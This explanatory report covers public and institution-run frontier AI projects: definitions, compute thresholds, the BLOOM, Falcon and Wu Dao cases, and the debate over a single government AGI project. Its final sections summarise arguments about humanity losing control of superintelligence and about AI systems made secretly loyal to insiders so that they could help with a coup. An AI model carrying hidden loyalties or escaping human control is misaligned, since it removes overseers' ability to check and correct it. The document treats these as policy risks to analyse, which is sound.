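# State-run and institution-run frontier AI projects and how they are governed

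## What makes an AI project state-run or institution-run

Commercial labs such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind build most of the world's strongest artificial intelligence models. Governments, state agencies, universities, public research bodies and a few religious organisations also build models, or plan to, and their projects vary a good deal. A ministry may run its own laboratory, a company may train its models on computing time that the state provides, or a group of universities may share a national supercomputer. To compare these projects with commercial labs, we need to define the "frontier" that many of them aim to reach and determine who actually runs them.

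### The frontier as a moving line

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability any model has yet reached. This excludes models built for a single task, such as weather forecasting or protein-structure prediction, however well they perform it. The term has no agreed meaning beyond that. *A Frugal AI Framework for India* (2026) notes that some definitions rest on relative capability, others on risk or computing power, and that some writers dismiss the word as hype.

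A definition by capability needs a cut-off for "near". The Frontier Model Forum, a non-profit funded by AI companies' membership fees, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms every other model that has been widely deployed for at least twelve months (*Our mission*). *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) applies nearly the same test to both models and whole systems, which may trail the best current performance across a wide range of general benchmarks by at most twelve months. Under either test, a model can qualify as frontier and stop qualifying within a year, even if the model itself doesn't change.

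A model can count as frontier and still be visibly weaker than the leader. The Tom's Hardware article *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that in late November 2026, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of many benchmarks, with 65 points, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, had 47. The article put the Chinese lag at up to nine months, which is a rough estimate but falls inside the twelve-month limit.

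Laws more often draw the line by training compute, as the Washington think tank Third Way observes. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). Regulators care about capability, but Brundage and colleagues explain that proxies such as compute are often easier to administer and more predictable for companies. The European Union's AI Act imposes extra duties above 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP, including model evaluations and incident reports, as *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) sets out. California's definition, which the California Department of Technology publishes, starts above 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP and counts both the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward).

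Fixed compute thresholds go out of date. In March 2025, *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) placed 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP at the frontier and 10<sup>26</sup> above it. By the end of that year, California had made 10<sup>26</sup> the minimum in its legal definition of a frontier model. State law requires the California Department of Technology to review the definition every year, starting by 1 January 2027. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) examines a threshold that would adjust automatically, covering every new model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest model so far.

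Even an up-to-date figure for computing power can mislead. Early rules focused on the amount used in pre-training, the phase in which a language model learns from a very large body of text. Brundage and colleagues point out that reinforcement learning and the computation a finished model performs while it answers have since grown in relative importance. A developer can use either to raise capability without increasing the pre-training count.

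Public projects labelled "frontier" are often well behind the best commercial models, so the label needs to be checked for each project. Telecompaper's *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* applies it to the European Future AI Initiative, a joint laboratory that has no model to measure because it expects to begin operations in the second quarter of 2027. The French presidency, in the Élysée's *L'Europe lance EFAI* (2026), announced the same initiative as research in sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country or bloc can build, run and control without depending on foreign suppliers. A model well short of the frontier could meet that goal. Where a model exists, the best check is to compare its benchmark results with those of the models that led a year earlier.

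### Who owns, who pays, who operates, who decides

Asking whether a project is "public" or "private" combines four questions: who owns the organisation, its machines and the trained model; who provides the money or computing time; who hires the staff and runs the work from day to day; and who decides what to train and whether to release it. The person or body making those decisions need not be the owner, the funder or the operator.

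Contractors run all but one of the US Department of Energy's national laboratories. The exception, the National Energy Technology Laboratory, is both government-owned and government-operated, according to Bureauify's *DOE National Laboratories*, an unofficial directory. The use of contractors dates from the wartime Manhattan Project. The government sets the research objectives and keeps necessary controls over security, safety and spending, while a university, company or non-profit carries out daily operations, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Management & Operating (M&O) Contracts*. For example, the University of California operates Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory under a contract that requires it to accomplish the missions the department assigns. The department must review the need for each contractor-run laboratory at least every five years, and it can put a contract out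 to competition instead of extending it.

Governments accept this indirect arrangement largely because it helps them recruit. The Congressional Research Service's *Federally Funded Research and Development Centers (FFRDCs)* explains that many federal limits on pay and hiring do not bind contractors. This matters for AI because public employers compete with commercial labs for the same few people. The Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's AI programme, relies on these contractor-run laboratories.

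Other arrangements divide the four roles differently. *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* (Kalash, 2026) describes how India supports domestic AI companies such as Sarvam AI with public funding and computing time. According to Libnanews' *Intelligence artificielle*, a consortium of states will be the shareholder of the planned European laboratory.

| Arrangement and example | Owner | Who pays | Who operates | Who decides on training and release |
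|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government agency: National Energy Technology Laboratory | US government | Federal budget | Energy Department | Energy Department |
| Government-owned laboratory under contract: Lawrence Berkeley | US government | Mainly the federal budget | University of California | The department assigns missions; the university manages the work |
| Subsidised company: Sarvam AI | Private shareholders; reports of a possible small state stake | Investors, with public support | The company | The company |
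| University consortium: the Swiss model Apertus | ETH Zurich and EPFL, both federal universities | Mainly the Swiss federal budget | The universities and their supercomputing centre | The universities |
| Non-profit: Allen Institute for AI, United States | No shareholders | Donors and research grants | The institute | The institute |
| Body owned by several states: European Future AI Initiative (planned) | A consortium of states | Companies in money, computing time and engineering; states in computing time | A non-profit laboratory | The laboratory chooses projects; release terms remain open |

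When a church sponsors a company, control is divided in another way. Longbeard, a private software firm that works with Catholic institutions, makes Magisterium AI, an assistant that uses Church documents to answer questions. The doctrine comes from the Church, but Longbeard owns the product and decides whether to release it.

In a state-run project, a government or one of its agencies controls the goals, the staff and the release decisions. In a state-backed project, a government funds or partly owns the project, but others run it. In an institution-run project, a university, public research body, non-profit or religious organisation is in control. The category depends on who controls the project, not on who owns or pays for it, so Apertus is institution-run although taxpayers cover most of its cost, and Sarvam AI is state-backed. The contractor-run laboratories are harder to classify because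 their scientists may not work directly for the government. The University of California, for example, employs those at Berkeley. These laboratories are closer to state-run, since the department assigns their missions and can replace the contractor.

Some proposals deliberately separate ownership from control. Kalash argues that a state with shares in an AI company should hold them through a separate public fund, with voting rights capped or suspended and no special power over what the company's models produce. The state would then share in the profits without directing the company.

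A government can also control an AI project without owning it. In 2026 the US government directed a temporary restriction on access to Anthropic's model Fable 5, while the company remained privately owned. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* reads the dispute as part of soft nationalisation, the growth of government control over private AI companies without a change of owner. It argues that formal seizure is the extreme end of a continuum, and that custody of the model, authority over its release and control of access are better indicators of control than share ownership. This seems true of public projects too, since a government can own all of a laboratory's machines and still let its scientists publish what they like.

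### Aims, resources and oversight

Public projects differ from commercial labs in what they are for, what they have to work with, and who can check or stop them.

The baseline for comparison is the commercial lab, which raises capital from investors who expect a return and earns revenue by selling access to its models. A board of directors supervises its executives. Kalash notes that many leading AI companies owe their valuations to expectations of future dominance, while their present business remains capital-intensive and uncertain. A commercial lab usually writes its own main safety rules and publishes them in a framework. According to The Cairo Review, for example, OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets capability thresholds for cyber, biological and chemical risks and for AI self-improvement, and requires stronger controls for a model that reaches one. Outsiders have limited means of verifying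 compliance. Brundage and colleagues report that most third-party assessments draw on public information and public products, and that a developer that grants deeper access can substantially influence the timing, scope and publication of the results.

A public project may have no product to sell and may not need the best model in the world. Xinhua's *综述丨模型迭代注重效能 应用治理同步推进* (2026) reports on a brief of 22 November 2026 from the United Nations' independent scientific panel on AI. According to the panel, countries can acquire AI capability by building frontier models, using existing systems or adapting open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone may download and run. The panel says the right choice depends on the problem, the available resources and national priorities. A fair comparison therefore starts from what each project set out to do. Scoring below commercial models counts against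 a project that promised to match the commercial leaders, but not against a university model built for open research.

A project's resources include computing power and staff as well as money. Public bodies often contribute computing time instead of cash, and the salaries they can offer limit whom they can hire. An announced total may combine money, donated processors and engineers on loan, which makes it hard to compare with a company's capital.

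Oversight is different in kind when a government builds models, because it may be both owner and regulator, whereas a commercial lab's regulators are at least formally separate from its owners. Kalash warns that a state cannot credibly be shareholder, customer, regulator and competition authority at once without firewalls between the roles. He is writing about small state holdings in private companies, but the problem is surely greater when the state runs the whole project. Rules written for companies may also suit state projects poorly. For example, California limits its "large frontier developer" category to developers with annual gross revenues above $500 million, but revenue is a poor measure of the size of a lab funded by public appropriations.

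### From GPU-hours to training compute

Public computing centres usually allocate time in GPU-hours, where one GPU-hour is one AI processor working for one hour. Legal thresholds and most comparisons of models use FLOP. A short formula connects them:

**training compute (FLOP) = GPU-hours × 3,600 × peak operations per second × share of peak achieved**

GPU-hours are the number of processors multiplied by the hours each one ran, so running 1,000 processors for 100 hours equals 100,000 GPU-hours. The factor 3,600 converts hours to seconds, because manufacturers state processor speed per second.

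Peak operations per second is the theoretical maximum on the manufacturer's data sheet. It depends on the processor, so GPU-hours alone are a poor measure of compute. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* explains that the same number of hours yields more operations on today's hardware than on hardware from ten years ago. The peak also depends on the number format, since a chip works faster on 16-bit numbers than on 32-bit ones. Some data sheets add a higher figure that assumes sparsity. That figure applies only to running a finished model, so using it would inflate an estimate of training compute.

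The last term, also called utilisation, corrects for the gap between a processor's speed on its data sheet and its speed in a real run. Processors sit idle while they wait for data from memory or from one another, and some calculations don't divide evenly among thousands of chips. Epoch AI's *Estimation* gives 30–50% as typical for large distributed training runs. A team that makes little effort to optimise may do much worse; Epoch AI cites one subjective estimate of 10%.

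A hypothetical GPU with a peak of 10<sup>15</sup> operations per second, running at 40% utilisation, performs 3,600 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4, or 1.44 × 10<sup>18</sup>, FLOP in an hour. At that rate, reaching the European threshold of 10<sup>25</sup> FLOP would take about 7 million GPU-hours, and reaching California's 10<sup>26</sup> would take about 70 million. The European figure would be roughly 9 million GPU-hours at 30% utilisation and under 6 million at 50%.

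The formula gives a model's training compute only if all the hours went into training that model. An allocation normally also covers experiments, failed runs and tests, so applying the formula to a whole allocation gives an upper limit. Epoch AI records fine-tuning separately from its main figure, whereas California's rule includes it, so one model can have two correct totals. When a developer publishes the architecture and the amount of training data, Epoch AI prefers to count the operations directly. For the usual kind of language model, that means multiplying six by the number of parameters, the number of training tokens (the word fragments a model reads) and the number of passes over the data. Even the estimates that Epoch AI rates "confident" have a margin of error of about a factor of three in either direction.

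## The first large models built by public institutions, 2020–2024

OpenAI introduced GPT-3 in May 2020, and public institutions soon tried to match its 175 billion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts as it learns). The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence presented Wu Dao 2.0 in 2021. A volunteer collaboration called BigScience trained BLOOM on a French national supercomputer and released it in 2022. Abu Dhabi's Technology Innovation Institute followed with Falcon in 2023. The largest Falcon is the only one of these models with a documented claim to have come close to the best commercial models available the month it was released, and none of the three projects stayed near the frontier.

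### Wu Dao 2.0

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), a government-backed research institute, announced Wu Dao 2.0 on 1 June 2021. Its 1.75 trillion parameters beat the record of 1.6 trillion held by Google's Switch Transformer, according to *Beijing AI academy unveils world's largest pre-trained deep learning model* (Global Times, 2021). Tang Jie, a professor at Tsinghua University and BAAI's vice director of academics, led the work (Tsinghua University, *A big new player in large-scale natural-language AI*). He told Analytics India Magazine that he wanted machines to think like humans and go beyond the Turing test (*Wu Dao 2.0*). *Chinese AI lab challenges Google, OpenAI* (Du, 2021) reported that senior people at the academy believed they were in a race.

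Wu Dao had ten times as many parameters as GPT-3, but the two counts are not directly comparable. GPT-3 uses all its parameters on every token, whereas Wu Dao is a mixture-of-experts model, which contains many parallel sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. Developers can therefore add parameters by adding experts, without a matching rise in computation. *FastMoE* (2021) describes a system for training such models, in which model size grows in proportion to the number of experts, and Tech Newsday's *China Launches A More Advanced GPT-3 Model* (2021) reports that BAAI used it for Wu Dao. Switch Transformer is the fairer comparison because it is also a mixture of experts, and Wu Dao had only about 9% more parameters.

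*Evolution of Natural Language Processing Technology* (2023) reports that BAAI trained Wu Dao 2.0 on 4.9 terabytes of images and text, including 1.2 terabytes of Chinese and English text, and claimed that the model matched or beat the best results on nine benchmarks. It also reports that the details of the training data are unknown. There appears to be no full technical paper that would let outsiders check those scores or work out what processors, how many GPU-hours and how much money the training took. The model's licence terms are also unclear.

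BAAI could reach users through 22 partner companies, including the phone maker Xiaomi and the video company Kuaishou. After the release of version 1.0 in March 2021, Hecate He reported in the technology publication Synced that the team also planned to offer businesses and individuals access through an online interface.

### BLOOM

BLOOM grew out of conversations in late 2020 and early 2021 about how to use Jean Zay, a French supercomputer. *BigScience* (Akiki, Pistilli and colleagues, 2022) names the participants as Thomas Wolf of Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models, and officials from GENCI and IDRIS, the French public bodies that own and operate it. They settled on a language model of around 100 billion parameters. Companies were training such models privately, without oversight from other researchers or the people the technology might harm. The application for computing time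 promised openness, inclusion and responsibility instead.

More than 1,200 people registered, and the organisers could trace direct contributions from 365 of them, who lived in 38 countries. The French state supplied the computing time, but the collaboration decided what to train and how to release it, so the project was institution-run.

BLOOM has 176 billion parameters, almost exactly as many as GPT-3. It was trained on ROOTS, a 1.6-terabyte collection of text in 46 natural languages and 13 programming languages. Le Scao, Fan and colleagues (2022), in *BLOOM*, report that the final training run took about three and a half months on 384 Nvidia A100 processors and used 1,082,990 compute hours. They give the size of the computing grant in hours rather than euros.

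These figures can be used to check the formula for converting GPU-hours to FLOP. An A100 peaks at 312 trillion operations per second, and BigScience planned on about 32% of that as useful work, which gives roughly 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> FLOP. Calculating directly from the parameters and the 366 billion training tokens gives the same answer. *What Language Model to Train if You Have One Million GPU Hours?* (Le Scao, Wang and colleagues, 2022) puts the budget at about 23% above GPT-3's.

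BLOOM came out in July 2022. On HELM, a set of English-language tests run by outside researchers, it was roughly level with the original GPT-3, then two years old, and trailed an Anthropic model, Meta's open model OPT and OpenAI's newer InstructGPT davinci v2. On a standard programming test, BLOOM solved 15.5% of problems at the first attempt, while OpenAI's much smaller Codex, which specialised in code, solved 28.8%. BLOOM therefore failed the twelve-month test for a frontier model, at least in English.

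BigScience built BLOOM to work in other languages as well as English. In its trials with small models, multilingual training lowered the average English score from 41.7% to 38.6%. But with that training, BLOOM often matched a dedicated translation model after seeing a single example, although it translated very badly between Swahili and Yoruba, which made up little of its training data.

### How BigScience governed itself

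BigScience began with ten proposed working groups and ended with thirty, covering subjects from engineering and evaluation to law. Each had chairs, who spoke to one another every two weeks, and participants could start new groups. Groups made decisions by consensus, and before moving on, a group was supposed to address the concerns of everyone directly affected or with relevant expertise. This gave participants real power to object, but nobody could make a volunteer finish a task. BigScience had no legal entity, signed no employment contracts and could not pay contributors. Its structure was designed to spread power beyond companies, but when consensus was too slow for a deadline, the company Hugging Face often assigned its own staff to the problem. Akiki and colleagues doubt that the project would have succeeded otherwise.

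The ethical charter set out shared values, including inclusivity, openness, reproducibility and responsibility. Volunteers drafted it in fortnightly meetings and written comments, and participants adopted the final version through a questionnaire. This let people without time for the debates take part, but left less room to argue over individual points. The charter was a moral commitment and did not legally bind members or users. Its practical influence came through the groups that chose the data and wrote the licence.

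Data governance was the most ambitious part. Jernite, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Data Governance in the Age of Large-Scale Data-Driven Language Technology*, proposed a chain of binding agreements:

1. Rights-holders, such as authors and newspapers, decide whether to share their text.
2. Providers pass the text to hosts under a licence that may restrict its use, for example to research.
3. Hosts license it to model developers, who inherit every earlier restriction and may not redistribute it.
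4. If someone finds their private or copyrighted material there without their consent, the host must remove it. Developers may have to fetch fresh copies periodically so that deleted text does not stay in circulation.

A stewardship organisation would supply template licences and bring everyone together, but it would not be a party to the agreements, so it would have no contract of its own to enforce.

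BigScience ran out of time to establish this organisation before training started. It sought explicit permission from some providers, including the newspaper *Le Monde*, but 38% of the ROOTS corpus came from OSCAR, a filtered crawl of the web, where asking every author was hardly possible. The team ran automatic searches to strip personal details from that portion. It kept sources separate until the last stages of processing so that they stayed traceable, and it opened only 223 of the corpus's 498 datasets to direct access because of licences, privacy risks and agreements with the original custodians. Even with a working removal system, deleting a text from the dataset would not have deleted what a trained model had already learned from it.

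Finally, BigScience released BLOOM under a licence that lets anyone use the model free of charge but contains 13 restrictions on harmful uses, based on the charter and the model's known limitations. The restrictions also cover modified versions and models trained on BLOOM's outputs. The code has a separate licence, Apache 2.0, which is a standard open-source licence without such restrictions. The model licence had a legal basis that the charter lacked, because a user who broke its terms lost permission to use the model. But BigScience could not see what people did with copies on their own machines or recall those copies. The project also had no legal entity behind it, so it is unclear who would have gone to court to enforce the licence.

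### Falcon

The Technology Innovation Institute (TII), a research institute of the Abu Dhabi government, took a more conventional approach, using an in-house team. *The Falcon Series of Open Language Models* (Almazrouei, Alobeidli and colleagues, 2023) describes how the team began building its software in August 2022 and started training that December. The team's stated purpose was to foster open science and an open ecosystem of language models. It settled technical questions through experiments on models of 1 to 3 billion parameters, and each experiment took between a night and a few days. At least two members, Daniel Hesslow and Julien Launay, had also worked on BLOOM.

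TII trained Falcon-40B on 1 trillion tokens using 384 A100s, the same number used for BLOOM. For Falcon-180B, it rented up to 4,096 A100s from Amazon's cloud service and trained on 3.5 trillion tokens. While BigScience had relied heavily on people to choose sources, the Falcon team mostly filtered the web automatically and removed duplicates. The team found that training on web text alone could produce better models than training on curated collections. This approach gave TII nearly ten times as much training text as BLOOM had.

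TII released Falcon-180B in September 2023 and ranked it among the world's three best language models, with OpenAI's GPT-4, then six months old, and Google's PaLM-2 Large. *A Review of Multi-Modal Large Language and Vision Models* (2024) repeats the comparison with GPT-4, but the Falcon team named PaLM-2 Large as the closest match in its own summary. In its survey of the field, the team listed GPT-4 and PaLM-2 as early frontier models but did not include Falcon. By TII's own scores, Falcon-180B probably met the twelve-month test, which makes it the strongest of the three cases.

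Falcon-40B has an Apache 2.0 licence, but TII put the larger Falcon-180B under its own "responsible use" licence. Hardware also limited access to Falcon-180B, which needs at least 320 gigabytes of memory to run well, far more than a home computer has.

| | Wu Dao 2.0 | BLOOM | Falcon-40B | Falcon-180B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | June 2021 | July 2022 | 2023 | September 2023 |
| Parameters | 1.75 trillion (mixture of experts) | 176 billion | 40 billion | 180 billion |
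| Training data | 4.9 TB of text and images | 366 billion tokens | 1 trillion tokens | 3.5 trillion tokens |
| Processors | No known figure | 384 A100s | 384 A100s | 4,096 A100s |
| GPU-hours | No known figure | 1.08 million | 0.4–0.7 million (estimate) | 7–11 million (estimate) |
| Training compute (FLOP) | No known figure | 3.9 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 2.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> | 3.8 × 10<sup>24</sup> |
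| Licence | Unclear | Free, with 13 use restrictions | Apache 2.0 | TII's responsible-use licence |
| Nearest commercial model | Unverified | GPT-3 (2020) | Chinchilla (2022) | PaLM-2 Large (2023) |

The Falcon estimates assume 30–50% utilisation.

### Why they did not stay near the frontier

Almazrouei and colleagues estimated in 2023 that open models, most of them from companies, trailed closed ones by about 18 months in training compute, and that the gap was not widening. An 18-month lag still falls outside a twelve-month frontier, and a project has to keep training larger models just to stop the lag from growing. Public projects could not do this, and observers have offered several reasons why.

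Queues on shared computers are the weakest of these explanations. BLOOM had 52 dedicated nodes of eight processors each for 18 weeks, so its final run did not have to wait behind other users. TII rented its machines. There is no evidence either way for Wu Dao. The size of the computer seems to have mattered more. Falcon-180B used more processors in one run than all of Jean Zay had when BigScience was being planned, which was nearly 2,700.

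BLOOM's reliance on a one-off computing grant explains much about how it turned out. The dates of the allocation fixed when the training data had to be ready, so groups rushed to do work in parallel that should have been done in sequence. The grant also covered only one attempt. While BigScience was at work, other researchers showed that developers had been making models too large and training them on too little text. For BLOOM's computing budget, their results pointed to a model with 50 billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens. BigScience couldn't have followed that advice because its dataset, ROOTS, held only about 341 billion tokens. A lab with another large run ahead could have collected more text and tried again. BigScience ended its organised work in May 2022, and its successors took on narrower subjects such as code.

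The same explanation does not fit Falcon, because TII used about fifteen times as much compute to train the 180-billion-parameter model as the 40-billion-parameter one and had time to apply the new findings. BAAI also released two versions of Wu Dao within three months, although the terms of its funding are unclear.

Low pay may have held these projects back, but this is hard to prove. Only 24 BigScience contributors answered a closing survey. Most of them were volunteers, and respondents asked for more funding and firmer direction. The final training run went smoothly, with one or two processor failures a week and one brief disruption to the model's learning, so unpaid work did not obviously lead to poor engineering. But volunteers had no obligation to stay for a second model. There are no comparable figures on salaries at BAAI or TII.

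The lack of product revenue affected BLOOM and Falcon differently. BigScience gave its model away and had no legal entity that could have raised money. TII also gave its models away, yet it could afford nearly ten times BLOOM's compute, so a rich sponsor can replace revenue from customers for a while. The commercial labs of the time also depended on investors. The difference is probably that sales help a company justify a larger training run to its investors, whereas a public project needs its sponsor to decide again each time. BigScience, TII and BAAI did not publish accounts that would settle the point, and BAAI's partnerships may have brought in some income.

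The evidence that a lack of user feedback held these models back is more direct. BLOOM matched the original GPT-3 but performed worse than InstructGPT, which OpenAI had trained further on human-written answers and human judgements of answer quality. BigScience fine-tuned its own version, BLOOMZ, on existing datasets. BLOOMZ followed instructions much better than BLOOM in many languages, but its score on the programming test fell from 15.5% to 12.1%. The Falcon paper focuses on pre-training and leaves most later refinement to future work, although TII did release a chat version. InstructGPT's advantage came partly from paid annotators, whom a public project could also hire. Conversations with millions of users are harder to replace, and open release makes them harder to collect because developers receive no data from people who run a downloaded model on their own machines.

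## The argument over a single government AGI project, 2023–2025

The teams behind Wu Dao, BLOOM and Falcon built models alongside the commercial labs. From 2023, a more drastic idea entered policy debate: one government, or several together, should run the only project that builds the most powerful AI. It would aim to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI system that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and perhaps superintelligence, which would far surpass people. The centralised project would absorb or replace a country's competing developers.

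### From shared laboratory to national race

The early proposals were mainly about safety. In May 2023 the policy analyst Samuel Hammond called in Politico for a "Manhattan Project for AI safety", with government data centres cut off from outside networks. The same month, Sam Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever of OpenAI proposed an international agency to oversee superintelligence. In October Jason Hausenloy, Andrea Miotti and Claire Dennis went further, proposing a Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC) that would be the only body in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Its member states would share the project, so they would have no reason to race one another.

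In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, recast the idea as a way for the United States and its allies to beat China. In *IV. The Project*, an essay in his series *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that some form of US government AGI project would exist by 2027 or 2028. The leading labs would merge more or less voluntarily, Congress would appropriate trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. He imagined a joint venture between labs, cloud companies and the government, much like the Pentagon's relationship with Boeing, rather than researchers employed by the army. His timetable depends on AGI arriving very soon, and Kannegieter (2024) argued in *AI Timelines and National Security* that the assumptions behind it needed more scrutiny.

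On 19 November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission recommended in its *2024 Report to Congress* that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of the report's 32 recommendations, and all 12 commissioners voted for the report. They asked Congress to let the executive branch sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. They also wanted the defence secretary to give AI supplies a "DX" rating, which puts a programme's orders ahead of others.

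The Commission defined AGI as surpassing "the sharpest human minds at every task", which is closer to what other writers call superintelligence. Its recommendation set no safety conditions and did not specify who would own the finished system. The money would go to companies under contract, so the programme could end up state-backed rather than state-run, despite its name. A month later, Katzke and Futerman (2024) judged in *The Manhattan Trap* that the call for a race had not yet had much influence on US military or industrial policy, which still aimed at a general technological lead over China.

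### The case for one project

Supporters rarely set out their reasoning step by step, but it comes to this:

1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage.
2. Private labs cannot stop a rival state from stealing it, and a government project could.
3. Competing labs have reason to neglect safety. A single project would end the domestic race and could spend part of its lead over foreign rivals on safety work.
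4. Elected governments, not company executives, should control so powerful a weapon.
5. Looser arrangements, such as regulating several labs, would not achieve these things.
6. Therefore, the government should bring development into one project under its control.

The security argument for a single government project starts from AI companies' weak defences. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, applied a five-level security scale from the research organisation RAND and found that no AI company had reached level three, at which a lab could probably stop criminal gangs or disloyal insiders. Resisting a state requires stronger security. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025) says the Chinese Communist Party has "almost certainly" penetrated all the leading US labs, though outsiders can hardly check this because such activity is secret. Aschenbrenner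 thinks only the government can provide the vetting, constant monitoring and physical protection that the work would need.

This shows that labs need government help with security, but not that they have to merge. In *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), the research group Forethought argues that a single project would have fewer security systems that could fail and more money to protect them. But it would also be a bigger prize, so attacks might be more serious and start earlier, and a very large project might have more staff and buildings to protect than several small ones. Forethought suspects that merging would do more to keep out weaker thieves than to keep out China, which has the means and the strongest motive to try harder. It also sees no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several labs, although its researchers say they are not security experts.

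Forethought accepts that a merger would reduce domestic racing, but perhaps not by much, because teams inside one project can still compete and regulation could restrain separate companies. Competition also has some safety benefits, because rivals examine one another's systems and publish safety research to look responsible. Aschenbrenner argues that regulation would be too slow for an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems speed up AI research so much that the situation changes every week. His argument depends on his forecast of how fast AI would advance.

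In his example of how a project might use a lead, safety tests on a new system give ambiguous results and its developers want to delay the next training run by three months. A project a year ahead of its rivals can wait and still be ahead, but one that is a month ahead will probably press on. Pooling every American lab's computing power might lengthen the lead. But Forethought points out that bureaucracy and the loss of competing ideas might shorten it, and that China might speed up in response. Politicians who had presented the project as a race would also find it hard to stop. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, add that a lead helps safety only if the government wants to use it that way. They see little sign of this in the Trump administration, which has declared that it wants global AI dominance.

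Aschenbrenner argues that courts, elections and the military's duty to refuse illegal orders have restrained governments for centuries, whereas the special governance structures of AI labs collapsed when first tested. This is a fair argument against leaving AGI to executives, but it assumes that those restraints would still work on a government with superintelligence.

He also claims that some form of government project is inevitable, so the only useful question is how to run it well. Belfield gives one reason to expect fewer developers: by 2030, a frontier training run might need data centres costing hundreds of billions of dollars. Forethought replies that rising costs reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. If training AGI cost $100 billion and the market were worth $250 billion, two companies could split the revenue and both make a profit. Competition law also works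 against monopolies. The government will surely want a large role for security reasons, but it can get one through contracts and partnerships with several companies.

### Whether it would provoke rivals

Katzke and Futerman grant that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that racing for it would be a mistake for that reason. To be decisive, the advantage would have to overcome nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack. China and Russia would therefore see an American project as a threat to their survival and have reason to attack its data centres and chip factories before it succeeded. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited.

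The United States could avoid this danger in only three ways. Its rivals might not understand the stakes, but the case for racing assumes they do. The United States might keep the project secret, but that is hardly possible for something so large. Or its rivals might hold back because they expected to win, in which case the United States could easily lose.

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a similar standoff in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Under what they call mutual assured AI malfunction, states hold back because each threatens to sabotage any rival that tries to pull ahead. Barnett and Scher note in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) that this requires security strong enough to keep dangerous models from terrorists but weak enough for rival states to observe and disrupt one another's work. A centralised project that kept China out completely would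 therefore remove the deterrent.

Rendall and colleagues describe three dangers: war, the United States losing the AI race, and humanity losing control of the AI itself. They have doubts about whether a state would start a war over a rival's AI programme. Leaders may regard superintelligence as science fiction, sabotage might not work, and it is hard to imagine one nuclear power attacking another over apparently harmless computing. But they also recall that the United States risked nuclear war in the Cuban missile crisis, and they worry that an AI race would make conflict more likely over Taiwan, which makes much of the world's supply of advanced chips. On loss of control, they quote a warning from *Superintelligence Strategy* that officials might accept a double-digit chance of it rather than fall behind.

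Katzke and Futerman think the United States and China face a trust dilemma. Because winning is so dangerous, each side would prefer that neither raced to build superintelligence, and would race only if it expected the other to. The objection that China will build it anyway, so restraint would only hand it the victory, would be right in a prisoner's dilemma, where each country does better by racing whatever the other does. In a trust dilemma, the two sides can avoid a race through an agreement that both can verify. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look very different from ordinary commercial AI.

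That seems optimistic. A superintelligence project would use the same kinds of chips and data centres that companies use to train commercial models. Rendall and colleagues also expect that better algorithms will eventually let developers reach superintelligence on widely available hardware, which would be much harder for inspectors to monitor.

Their case is stronger when they question whether China is racing at all. They find little of the secrecy that surrounded nuclear programmes, and little public talk from Beijing of reaching superintelligence first. The United States has itself loosened export controls on powerful chips, which would be odd if it were in an all-out race. This evidence can't settle the matter, because a secret programme would leave little public trace. But it does make announcing a national project as a response to a Chinese one risky, because the announcement could start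 a race.

These arguments count against racing more than against centralisation. Competing private companies can alarm Beijing too, and a single project could in principle make it easier for the United States to slow down. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, takes this possibility seriously. It argues that government control might make relations with China more hostile but would leave fewer organisations able to make a fatal mistake. It also notes that Washington and Moscow cooperated to limit the spread of nuclear weapons despite their rivalry. Forethought guesses that a merger would intensify the race with China, but considers the opposite possible.

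### Power without competitors

A single project would have no domestic rival with comparable systems. Forethought expects this to concentrate power in several ways. The project would have more resources than any one company has now, and fewer outsiders would have the expertise to expose wrongdoing. It would have less reason to sell its best systems, so everyone else would have weaker AI. It would also work more closely with the White House, which would leave fewer independent centres of power.

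In the extreme case, a small group could use the project to seize the state. Aschenbrenner cites the risk of a coup as a reason for government control, since a company with superintelligence might be able to overthrow the government. Forethought sees the same risk as a reason not to merge the labs. A coup becomes easier when one group has exclusive access to the most advanced systems, or when insiders can make those systems secretly loyal to particular people. Several competing labs would have a better chance of noticing such loyalties. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar develop the argument in Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), and add that a leader with a loyal AI workforce would no longer need the soldiers and officials whose refusal has stopped coups in the past. This weakens Aschenbrenner's appeal to existing institutions, because those institutions rely on people who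 can refuse orders.

Forethought's *AGI and World Government* considers whether the first project to build AGI could become a de facto world government if AI progress became fast enough.

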